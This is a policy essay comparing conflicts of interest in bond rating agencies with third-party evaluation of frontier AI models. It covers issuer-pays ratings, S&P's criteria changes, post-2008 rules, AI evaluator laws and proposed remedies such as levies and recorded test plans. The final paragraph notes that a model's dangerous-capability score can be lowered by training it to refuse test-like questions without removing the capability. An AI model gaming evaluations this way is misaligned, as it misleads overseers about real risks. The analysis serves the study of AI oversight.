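Evidence from the 1970s suggests that a rating agency gives higher ratings when issuers pay it. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines the early part of that decade, when Moody's already charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began to charge issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that promised high fees or had weak credit, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest.

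Both findings can be true, since payment by issuers may make an agency both better informed and more generous. A better informed agency has an advantage in detecting fraud. In fraud cases, S&P also risked losing one ordinary client among many, whereas a few banks controlled most of the CDO business. And comparing one very large agency with one small one can't separate the effects of payment and size.

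However, a rating agency doesn't have to be paid by a company to get access to its private information. Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could make companies disclose some of this information to all agencies under controlled conditions. Rule 17g-5 already does something like this for asset-backed bonds by letting other agencies obtain the data that the issuer gave to the agency it hired. A law could likewise give an evaluator access to an AI developer's records even if the developer neither chose nor paid that evaluator.

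### How AI evaluators get work and access

For now, evaluators' access depends mostly on the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside assessors obtain confidential information under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work. Kalkar and colleagues add that some developers have limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time.

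In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies, with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues write that by mid-October, Reuters was reporting a dispute over how much of the evaluators' findings would become public. They consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague.

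Embedding evaluators at AI companies could give them the kind of access that Egan-Jones lacked. But the developer still chooses the evaluator and negotiates what it may publish. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their view of which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues worry about this because evaluators and developers' employees already belong to the same small professional circle.

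Anthropic's safety policy has more detailed rules for outside review of its risk reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic selects the reviewers and consults its board, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal ties to its staff. Teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue are also unsuitable. The policy doesn't specify who pays the reviewers.

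Reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's redactions or its handling of the review. These terms address the publication problem well. The timing is weaker, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before the reviewers receive it. Anthropic hopes the review will be finished before the board and trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

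A full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The trust can also request a review at any time. So when Anthropic narrowed the AI research threshold in July 2026, it also narrowed the conditions under which an outside review is compulsory. Reviewers have to assess the report's reasoning and any disagreement with its main claims, but the policy doesn't require them to check whether the criteria have changed since the last report, or whether a model would have crossed the old threshold. They would be well placed to check both, since they see the unredacted evidence.

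### What the new laws cover

Several laws and bills provide for governments to designate or license evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The table compares how far each one governs an evaluator's changes to its own criteria. The Illinois and Connecticut rows follow Kalkar and colleagues' comparison.

| Law or bill | Must developers use an evaluator? | Who sets the criteria? | What happens when the criteria change? |
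|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | No | Each IVO proposes its own | The IVO reports the change in its next yearly report |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | It registers auditors, by 2029 | The registry's standards concern auditors' conduct | No rule listed |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, large developers every year from 2028 | Not specified | No rule listed |
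| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No, a pilot with up to five IVOs | The state sets the risk standards | The state decides on its own standards |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced July 2026 | Yes, very large developers at least every six months | Each IVO, in a plan the Commerce Department approves | No procedure for amendments; an IVO can lose its licence for departing from its plan |

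California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the rules for designation. An applicant must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. Once designated, it reports every year on its methods and on any changes to its application. If it drops a difficult test the week after filing a report, the state may not learn of the change for almost a year. The law doesn't require the organization to give a reason or to compare results under the old and new tests.

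The law also takes no position on who should pay. A developer may pay its evaluator at market rates, provided that the amount does not depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of influence, but issuers could influence rating agencies without tying fees to grades, because they could take their next deal to another agency.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 were stricter. In one, a state commission would have developed the standards for auditors, and an older one required IVOs to carry out the plans they had submitted, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers removed both provisions. They also removed a presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. That presumption would have made a lenient certificate very valuable in court, where an audit under the state's standards still counts as relevant evidence.

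The companion law, AB 1405, sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for auditors, according to CIO Dive. An honest, financially independent auditor could meet all of these standards and still replace a hard test with an easier one.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act went to US House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in December that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the bill set no binding federal safety standards.

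The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further than California's law. It would set by law some of the terms that evaluators now have to negotiate. It applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, who would have to hire a licensed IVO and give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to get the findings softened first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

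To get a licence, an IVO would file a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods and explains how it will keep the methods up to date. The Commerce Department would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The IVO would lose its licence if it departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or if its methods became obsolete.

These requirements are hard to reconcile without a procedure for amendments. An IVO that never changes its tests will eventually lose its licence for using obsolete ones. If it does change them, it can argue that its plan allowed for updates, and the licensing and verification sections don't require anyone to approve the new version. The department could add an approval requirement by regulation. Under the bill as drafted, a developer that materially modifies its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days, but the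 organisation checking that framework has no similar duty.

The gap matters because the bill's standard is loose. An IVO must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Competent evaluators could disagree widely about that, so their choice of benchmarks and metrics would determine much of the result.

### Competition among licensed evaluators

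The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the FRONTIER Act's market of competing evaluators. Each IVO would build a track record, and developers would avoid any that were slow, incompetent or expensive. The Commerce Department could take away the licence of an IVO whose work was biased or shoddy.

The foundation lists qualities that developers care about, and strictness is not among them, so the lowering of standards that Clark and Hadfield feared is a real possibility. Suppose the department's minimum rules would allow a model to solve up to 40 percent of a set of dangerous tasks without further safeguards. Four of five licensed IVOs think the limit should be 25 percent, and the fifth allows 40. A developer whose model scores 35 percent has a strong reason to hire the fifth. If enough developers do the same, the other four must loosen their limits or lose business, and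 the legal minimum becomes the standard in practice. Rating agencies catered to issuers in the same way.

The threat of losing a licence could deter evaluators from softening their criteria if they thought they were likely enough to be caught. Suppose softer criteria bring an IVO an extra $10 million a year, and its licence is worth $100 million. The threat outweighs the gain only if the chance of being caught is above 10 percent a year. If the department waits for a catastrophe to expose a bad assessment, the chance is probably much lower than that.

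The bill also lets the department order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If it repeated one assessment in ten, and each repeat had an even chance of exposing soft criteria, every assessment would carry a 5 percent risk for the IVO. One with five clients, reporting on each twice a year, would face a yearly risk of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

That is high enough to deter it. But the repeat has to use stricter or at least fixed criteria. If all the IVOs have loosened their tests together, a second IVO will confirm the first one's result.

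Lawsuits would add little pressure. The July text makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Some protection is arguably reasonable, since few organisations would assess a model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, but this immunity leaves an IVO with little to lose except its licence.

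### Proposed remedies

**Levies and pooled funds** would take control of payment away from developers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fee on developers, scaled to their size and the work involved. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and select, assign and pay the evaluators. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and gets its money from compulsory fees. Evaluators would bid for each job, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. It would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for passing a model or finding faults.

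An evaluator's independence depends partly on whether its funder is required to keep paying. Meta created a trust with an initial $130 million for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove content. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't easily dismiss a member who criticizes it, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding.

A pooled fund would be nearly every evaluator's largest customer, so an administrator with poor judgement, or under political pressure, could influence all of them at once. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms, published rules and yearly audits to limit this, but they acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. They also work for organisations in the evaluation business, so they have a stake in the idea. A pooled fund also wouldn't directly affect criteria. An evaluator with no reason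 to please a developer can still adopt a bad test because it is cheaper to run.

**Assignment by a regulator** is simpler. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can demand an expert review of a financial firm. It can appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so, and the firm pays either way. An AI regulator with this power could leave routine evaluations to the developer's chosen evaluator and demand a review when a result looked doubtful.

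The difficulty is finding enough evaluators. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps with dangerous biology, and two have worked for the developer, there is little choice. Rotating evaluators would also be hard, because each new one would need months to learn systems that change every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the developer. Some of the paper's contributors come from organisations that test or audit AI systems.

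Insurers can lose money if a test is too lenient, because they pay when an insured model does harm. If an evaluator softened its criteria, insurers could stop relying on it without waiting for a regulator. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit coverage.

Having insurers pay for evaluations could work fairly well for common harms, because insurers would soon learn from claims which evaluators had been careless, but it works badly for the largest harms. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would bear 1 percent of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, so it would have little reason to pay for the strictest test. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that accepted cheap evaluations could offer lower premiums.

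Recorded test plans address the criteria directly, regardless of who pays the evaluator. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, the evaluator records its questions, methods and required evidence before testing starts. It must document and justify any later change, and an oversight body reviews changes to the scope, budget or decision criteria. The report separates planned tests from later exploration.

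Suppose an evaluator plans to run 30 hacking tasks and to require more safeguards if the model solves 40 percent. The model solves 14, or 47 percent. The evaluator then decides that five of the tasks, all of which the model had solved, were ambiguous, and reports 9 out of 25, or 36 percent. The tasks may have been ambiguous. But if the plan had been recorded, the oversight body would at least see both figures and could ask why nobody had found fault with the 16 tasks the model failed.

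Kalkar and colleagues' plan lets evaluators follow up surprises as long as they label the extra work, which answers a possible objection from developers that a fixed plan would prevent this. A more serious weakness is that each plan covers only one assessment. The evaluator could leave the five tasks out of the plan for the next model and would have no change to justify. The oversight body would have to compare each new plan with the previous one, and the evaluator would have to give results under both, just as a developer should when it edits its own thresholds.

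Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics instead of checking the ones a company has picked. This would take the criteria away from the party with the most to gain, but it would also make the auditors' changes to them matter more. California and the FRONTIER Act would already have evaluators file their methods with the government. Either could also require an evaluator to file any change to its methods before using it on a client's model.

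## Whether the rules on rating agencies worked

Lawmakers intended the post-2008 rules to make ratings more accurate and to stop agencies from loosening their criteria in private. Economists have used default records and bond prices to test whether accuracy improved, and most of their findings are disappointing. But some of the best-known studies end before June 2015, when the SEC's rule on methodologies took effect, so they don't measure that rule's effect. The evidence on private loosening comes mainly from inspections and court cases and is more mixed.

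### Corporate ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies easier to sue. Before July 2010 an investor had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Afterwards the investor only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the bond properly. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies.

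Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, asked whether this threat improved ratings. They collected 26,625 rating announcements from January 2006 to May 2012 for bonds of American companies outside the financial industry. They compared announcements before and after the Act, adjusting for each company's debt, profits and share-price volatility.

Companies got lower ratings after the Act than similar companies had before it. The odds of a speculative grade rose by a factor of 1.19, so a company with a 40 percent chance of one before the Act would have about a 44 percent chance after it. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a speculative grade on a bond that did not default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A downgraded company's bonds lost an average of 1.02 percent of their price before the Act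 and 0.65 percent after it.

The researchers attribute this to one-sided penalties. Nobody sues an agency because a company it rated BB stayed solvent, so an agency that fears lawsuits will rate companies a little too low, and investors will learn to discount its ratings. The effects were strongest where Fitch had a small market share, which left Moody's and S&P with more future profit to protect.

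The false warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because most speculative bonds survive any given year. Nearly every speculative grade therefore counts as a false warning, so this result partly repeats the finding that agencies became harsher. That finding depends on how well the statistical adjustments captured the economic recovery, which raised the average rating in the sample from about BB+ to BBB- after the Act. The weaker reaction to downgrades is more persuasive, since it comes from investors' trades.

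The study's sample ends two years before the SEC finished its rules on internal controls, so the study mainly tests the effect of liability. Another part of the Act made agencies legally responsible, as experts, for ratings printed in a bond's registration documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print them. The market for new asset-backed bonds froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings in the documents for those bonds.

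Harsher ratings hurt some companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies.

*The Game Changer* (2021) reports a more favourable result. When Moody's and S&P put a company on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, a third rating, usually from Fitch, could decide whether the company counted as investment grade. After Dodd-Frank, fewer companies near the line sought a third rating, and that rating had a much weaker effect on what they paid to borrow. Dodd-Frank had also told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules, so companies had less to gain from a favourable third rating. The improvement may therefore have come from making ratings matter less, with little help from the supervision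 of agencies.

### How S&P won back commercial mortgage business

In July 2011 S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings for the Goldman Sachs and Citigroup deal, and for more than a year no bank hired it to rate similar deals. S&P published new criteria in September 2012, and JP Morgan hired it again a few weeks later. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*, studied how S&P's grades changed.

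An earlier version of *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) compared S&P's grade for each class of bonds in 153 commercial mortgage deals from 2008 to 2014 with the grades Moody's and Fitch gave the same class. The loans behind a class are the same whoever rates it, so any difference must come from the agencies. Before July 2011, S&P had agreed with its rivals on every class. After its return, its grades were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, or a fifth to a quarter of a notch higher excluding classes that every agency rated AAA. S&P was more generous only in the larger deals and for issuers with more business to offer. Its grades did not change in other types of commercial mortgage deal, where it had lost no clients. It recovered some of its lost market share, though price or contract terms may have helped. The published version also found that S&P had eased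 its standards.

A tenth of a notch is a small difference, and the researchers acknowledge that, on an optimistic reading, commercial interests have only a modest effect on ratings. But their method probably misses some of the leniency. Suppose Moody's requires 18 percent credit enhancement for AAA and S&P requires 14 percent. If the bank provides 18 percent to satisfy both, both agencies rate the class AAA, and S&P's lower standard does not show in the grades. Something like this seems to have happened in early 2011. S&P rated three of the deals in the sample using its blended constant, which lowered its requirement by at least four percentage points according to the SEC's later figures, but its grades matched those of its rivals.

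The new criteria came before the SEC's rule, but S&P had already done much of what the rule now requires, and more. It published a proposal, asked for comments and then published the final text. Investors could see what was happening, and one told Reuters that the change "just screams to me that they have to buy market share." S&P won business anyway, because the banks that create the bonds choose the agency. The criteria also gave analysts more freedom to adjust credit enhancement by judgement, so some of the generosity may have come from decisions that nobody could have predicted from the published text.

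### Prices of European asset-backed bonds

Since 2013 the EU has required issuers of asset-backed bonds to hire two rating agencies. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) examined the prices of 12,469 classes of these bonds from seven European countries for signs that investors distrusted the ratings. Investors might demand more interest on a class with only one published rating, because the issuer may have hidden a worse one. They might also distrust identical ratings from several agencies, because the agencies may all have been catering to the issuer.

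The table converts their estimates into percentage differences in the spread, which is the interest a bond pays above a benchmark rate. The comparisons hold the rating and other features of the bonds constant.

| Comparison | Spread, 1998 to 2007 | Spread, 2014 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more ratings instead of one | 19% lower | No clear difference |
| Three ratings instead of two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
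| Agencies agree instead of disagreeing | 19% higher | No clear difference |

The last row suggests that investors stopped worrying about catering, but the middle row suggests that they still worry about shopping, since an issuer with two ratings may be hiding a third. Among AAA bonds, classes with a single rating still paid more after the reforms.

The result on catering is the less secure of the two. Honest agencies often agree too, so agreement is a poor sign of catering. When Karimov and colleagues matched bonds with similar features, agreement made no significant difference in either period. The study also counts ratings only from the three largest agencies, so some bonds that appear to have a single rating may have had another from a smaller agency. A financial crisis came between the two periods, and the researchers leave open whether the crisis or the rules changed investors' behaviour.

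### What inspectors and courts have found

The SEC has inspected every registered agency each year since 2010, and its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists public reports from 2011 to April 2026. The early findings included basic failures. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methodologies, and that all the large agencies and six smaller ones had kept inadequate records of rating actions. The SEC did not name the agencies, so investors could not tell which ones had failed.

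Five years later, with the new rules in force, inspectors saw improved procedures but still found agencies departing from their criteria, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018). One of the larger agencies had issued a rating without applying any published methodology. These reports can't show whether breaches became rarer, because the number found also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look.

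European supervisors have had similar trouble. In 2020 ESMA fined Scope Ratings, a German agency, €640,000 for failing to systematically apply its methodology for covered bonds (bonds backed by loans that stay with the bank) and for failings in how it revised that methodology. In Britain, the FCA's *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) examined how a sample of agencies handled their methodologies and internal controls. *UK FCA findings on credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the FCA found good practice in some areas and room for improvement in others.

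The most instructive American case since the rules took effect is the SEC's February 2021 lawsuit against Morningstar Credit Ratings, a smaller agency. It covered 30 commercial mortgage deals, worth about $30 billion, that Morningstar had rated in 2015 and 2016. Morningstar's model estimated how each loan would perform if cash flow and the property's value fell. The SEC alleged that analysts could change the assumed declines loan by loan, that Morningstar had not told investors about such adjustments, and that it had no effective controls over them.

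Morningstar objected that the SEC was trying to regulate the substance of its methodology, which the 2006 Act forbids. A federal judge let the case proceed in January 2022, but Morningstar settled later that year, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The case still shows how much a published methodology can leave to analysts' discretion. S&P's blended constant was a single change that applied to nearly every deal. But if analysts choose a different adjustment for each loan, the agency has no new version of the methodology to publish, and an investor would need the reasons for hundreds of separate choices to know whether the agency had become more lenient.

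### What the rules changed

Material changes to criteria are now much easier to see. In January 2024 S&P Global (2024) proposed a framework that would alter 23 of its criteria documents. It predicted that this could raise up to 15 percent of its ratings of fixed-income funds by one notch, and up to 7 percent of one group of asset-backed ratings by as much as two. Investors using S&P's ratings had no comparable information in December 2010. Readers of the 2024 proposal can see that all the predicted changes were upward and ask why, although the direction alone doesn't make the changes wrong.

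*Managing for Ratings* examined companies whose ratings rose because of a change in corporate criteria. These companies later issued bonds at lower yields than similar companies, but their share prices showed no significant reaction. A change in criteria can therefore make borrowing cheaper even if shareholders learn nothing new from it.

Detailed disclosure had helped banks fit their mortgage pools to the agencies' models, but Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*, found that ordinary companies responded better. They used more than 20,000 S&P reports from 2008 to 2020, many of which gave the financial ratio at which S&P would consider a downgrade. For example, S&P might warn a company not to let its debt rise above four times its yearly earnings. The share of reports containing such a threshold rose from 9 percent in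 2007 to 70 percent in 2012.

Companies avoided crossing S&P's published downgrade thresholds. Their actual ratios showed a sharp break at the published thresholds but not at invented ones based on industry averages. Some of the improvement was real, because companies close to a threshold issued less debt, kept more equity and earned better margins. S&P didn't downgrade companies automatically for crossing a threshold. Only about 32 percent of breaches led to a downgrade or a worse outlook within a year, compared with a general rate of 18 percent.

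S&P also set looser thresholds where it had stronger conflicts of interest. Publishing a threshold can therefore discipline the rated company even when the agency favours some clients in setting it. The SEC's 2014 rules do not explain most of this disclosure, which had already spread by 2012. Huang and colleagues attribute it to pressure from regulators and investors, and to smaller competitors that advertised their openness.

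### What stayed the same, and what compliance costs

Under the rules, issuers still pay for ratings and choose who provides them, and the market is still concentrated. Carrier Management reported in 2013 that the three largest agencies earned about 94.7 percent of the industry's revenue. Their share has hardly changed since.

Ratings shopping also continued after the reforms. In GlobalCapital's *Seven years on, ratings reform still needs work*, investors complained that issuers of commercial mortgage bonds were publishing an agency's ratings for some classes of a deal but not others. An investor from MetLife saw no real alternative to the approach of the Franken amendment, which would have taken the choice of agency away from issuers. Another, from Vanguard, conceded that investors would have their own bias, since they would always choose the most conservative agency.

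Worries about inflated ratings have since spread to private credit, loans made outside banks and public bond markets. A response to a consultation by ESMA (2026) attaches an October 2025 *Financial Times* article headlined "Private loan credit ratings may be 'systemically' inflated, warns BIS" (the Bank for International Settlements).

The paperwork is modest for a large agency. According to a federal notice from June 2026, summarised in PRIA's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026), the record-keeping rule takes 11 agencies a total of about 3,883 hours a year. That averages about 350 hours each, or roughly a fifth of one employee's time, though it covers only one rule. Compliance costs fall more heavily on small agencies, because much of the work is the same however many ratings an agency sells. If compliance costs $1 million a year, an agency with $10 million in revenue spends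 10% of it on compliance, while an agency with $4 billion spends 0.025%.

How much this keeps competitors out is uncertain. Open Banker, a commentary site, quotes the SEC's admission that barriers to entry remain. It argues that the SEC overstates competition by counting all outstanding ratings, which makes an agency rating a thousand bonds from one company look as important as one rating a thousand companies. The complaint is fair, although the SEC (2025) also charts each agency's share of newly issued asset-backed and mortgage bonds.

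More entrants might not produce better ratings. Baghai and Becker cite Flynn and Ghent's finding that new agencies in structured finance gave higher ratings than the established ones. Rules that protect incumbents may therefore reduce the pressure to inflate ratings, but they also leave issuers and investors with fewer alternatives when an incumbent does poor work.

### Which findings apply to AI

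Much of this research depends on features of the bond market that AI evaluation lacks. Researchers can count false warnings by checking which companies defaulted, but many AI criteria have no such outcome to check against. Karimov and colleagues could infer investors' suspicions from interest rates, but no market prices safety assessments. The result on third ratings also has no close equivalent in AI, because it concerned a rating cutoff that mattered because of laws and investment mandates.

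The effect of one-sided penalties is less specific to bond markets. If an evaluator could be sued for passing a dangerous model but never for failing a harmless one, it would have a reason to fail more models, and officials would learn less from its warnings. That loss of information may be acceptable where a missed danger could kill thousands of people, though it was not worthwhile for corporate bonds. A developer that evaluates its own models has a commercial reason to pass too many, so such a penalty might partly correct its existing bias.

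S&P's experience in 2012 applies fairly directly to AI developers, since the lesson doesn't depend on default data. S&P loosened its criteria in public, investors objected, and the banks still hired it. A developer that publishes a looser threshold can likewise expect criticism, but its critics usually can't delay the model's release. Disclosure worked better in 2011, when investors' complaints about a presale report exposed the blended constant.

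Staff who run AI evaluations have discretion much like that in the Morningstar case. They decide how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and how much effort goes into drawing out its abilities. They can make these choices differently for each model, even when the test's questions and pass mark stay the same.

The encouraging result on published thresholds is harder to apply to AI evaluations. Apart from accounting tricks, a company can lower its ratio of debt to earnings only by owing less or earning more, and both make it a safer borrower. A developer can lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test either by removing the capability or by training the model to refuse questions that resemble the test.
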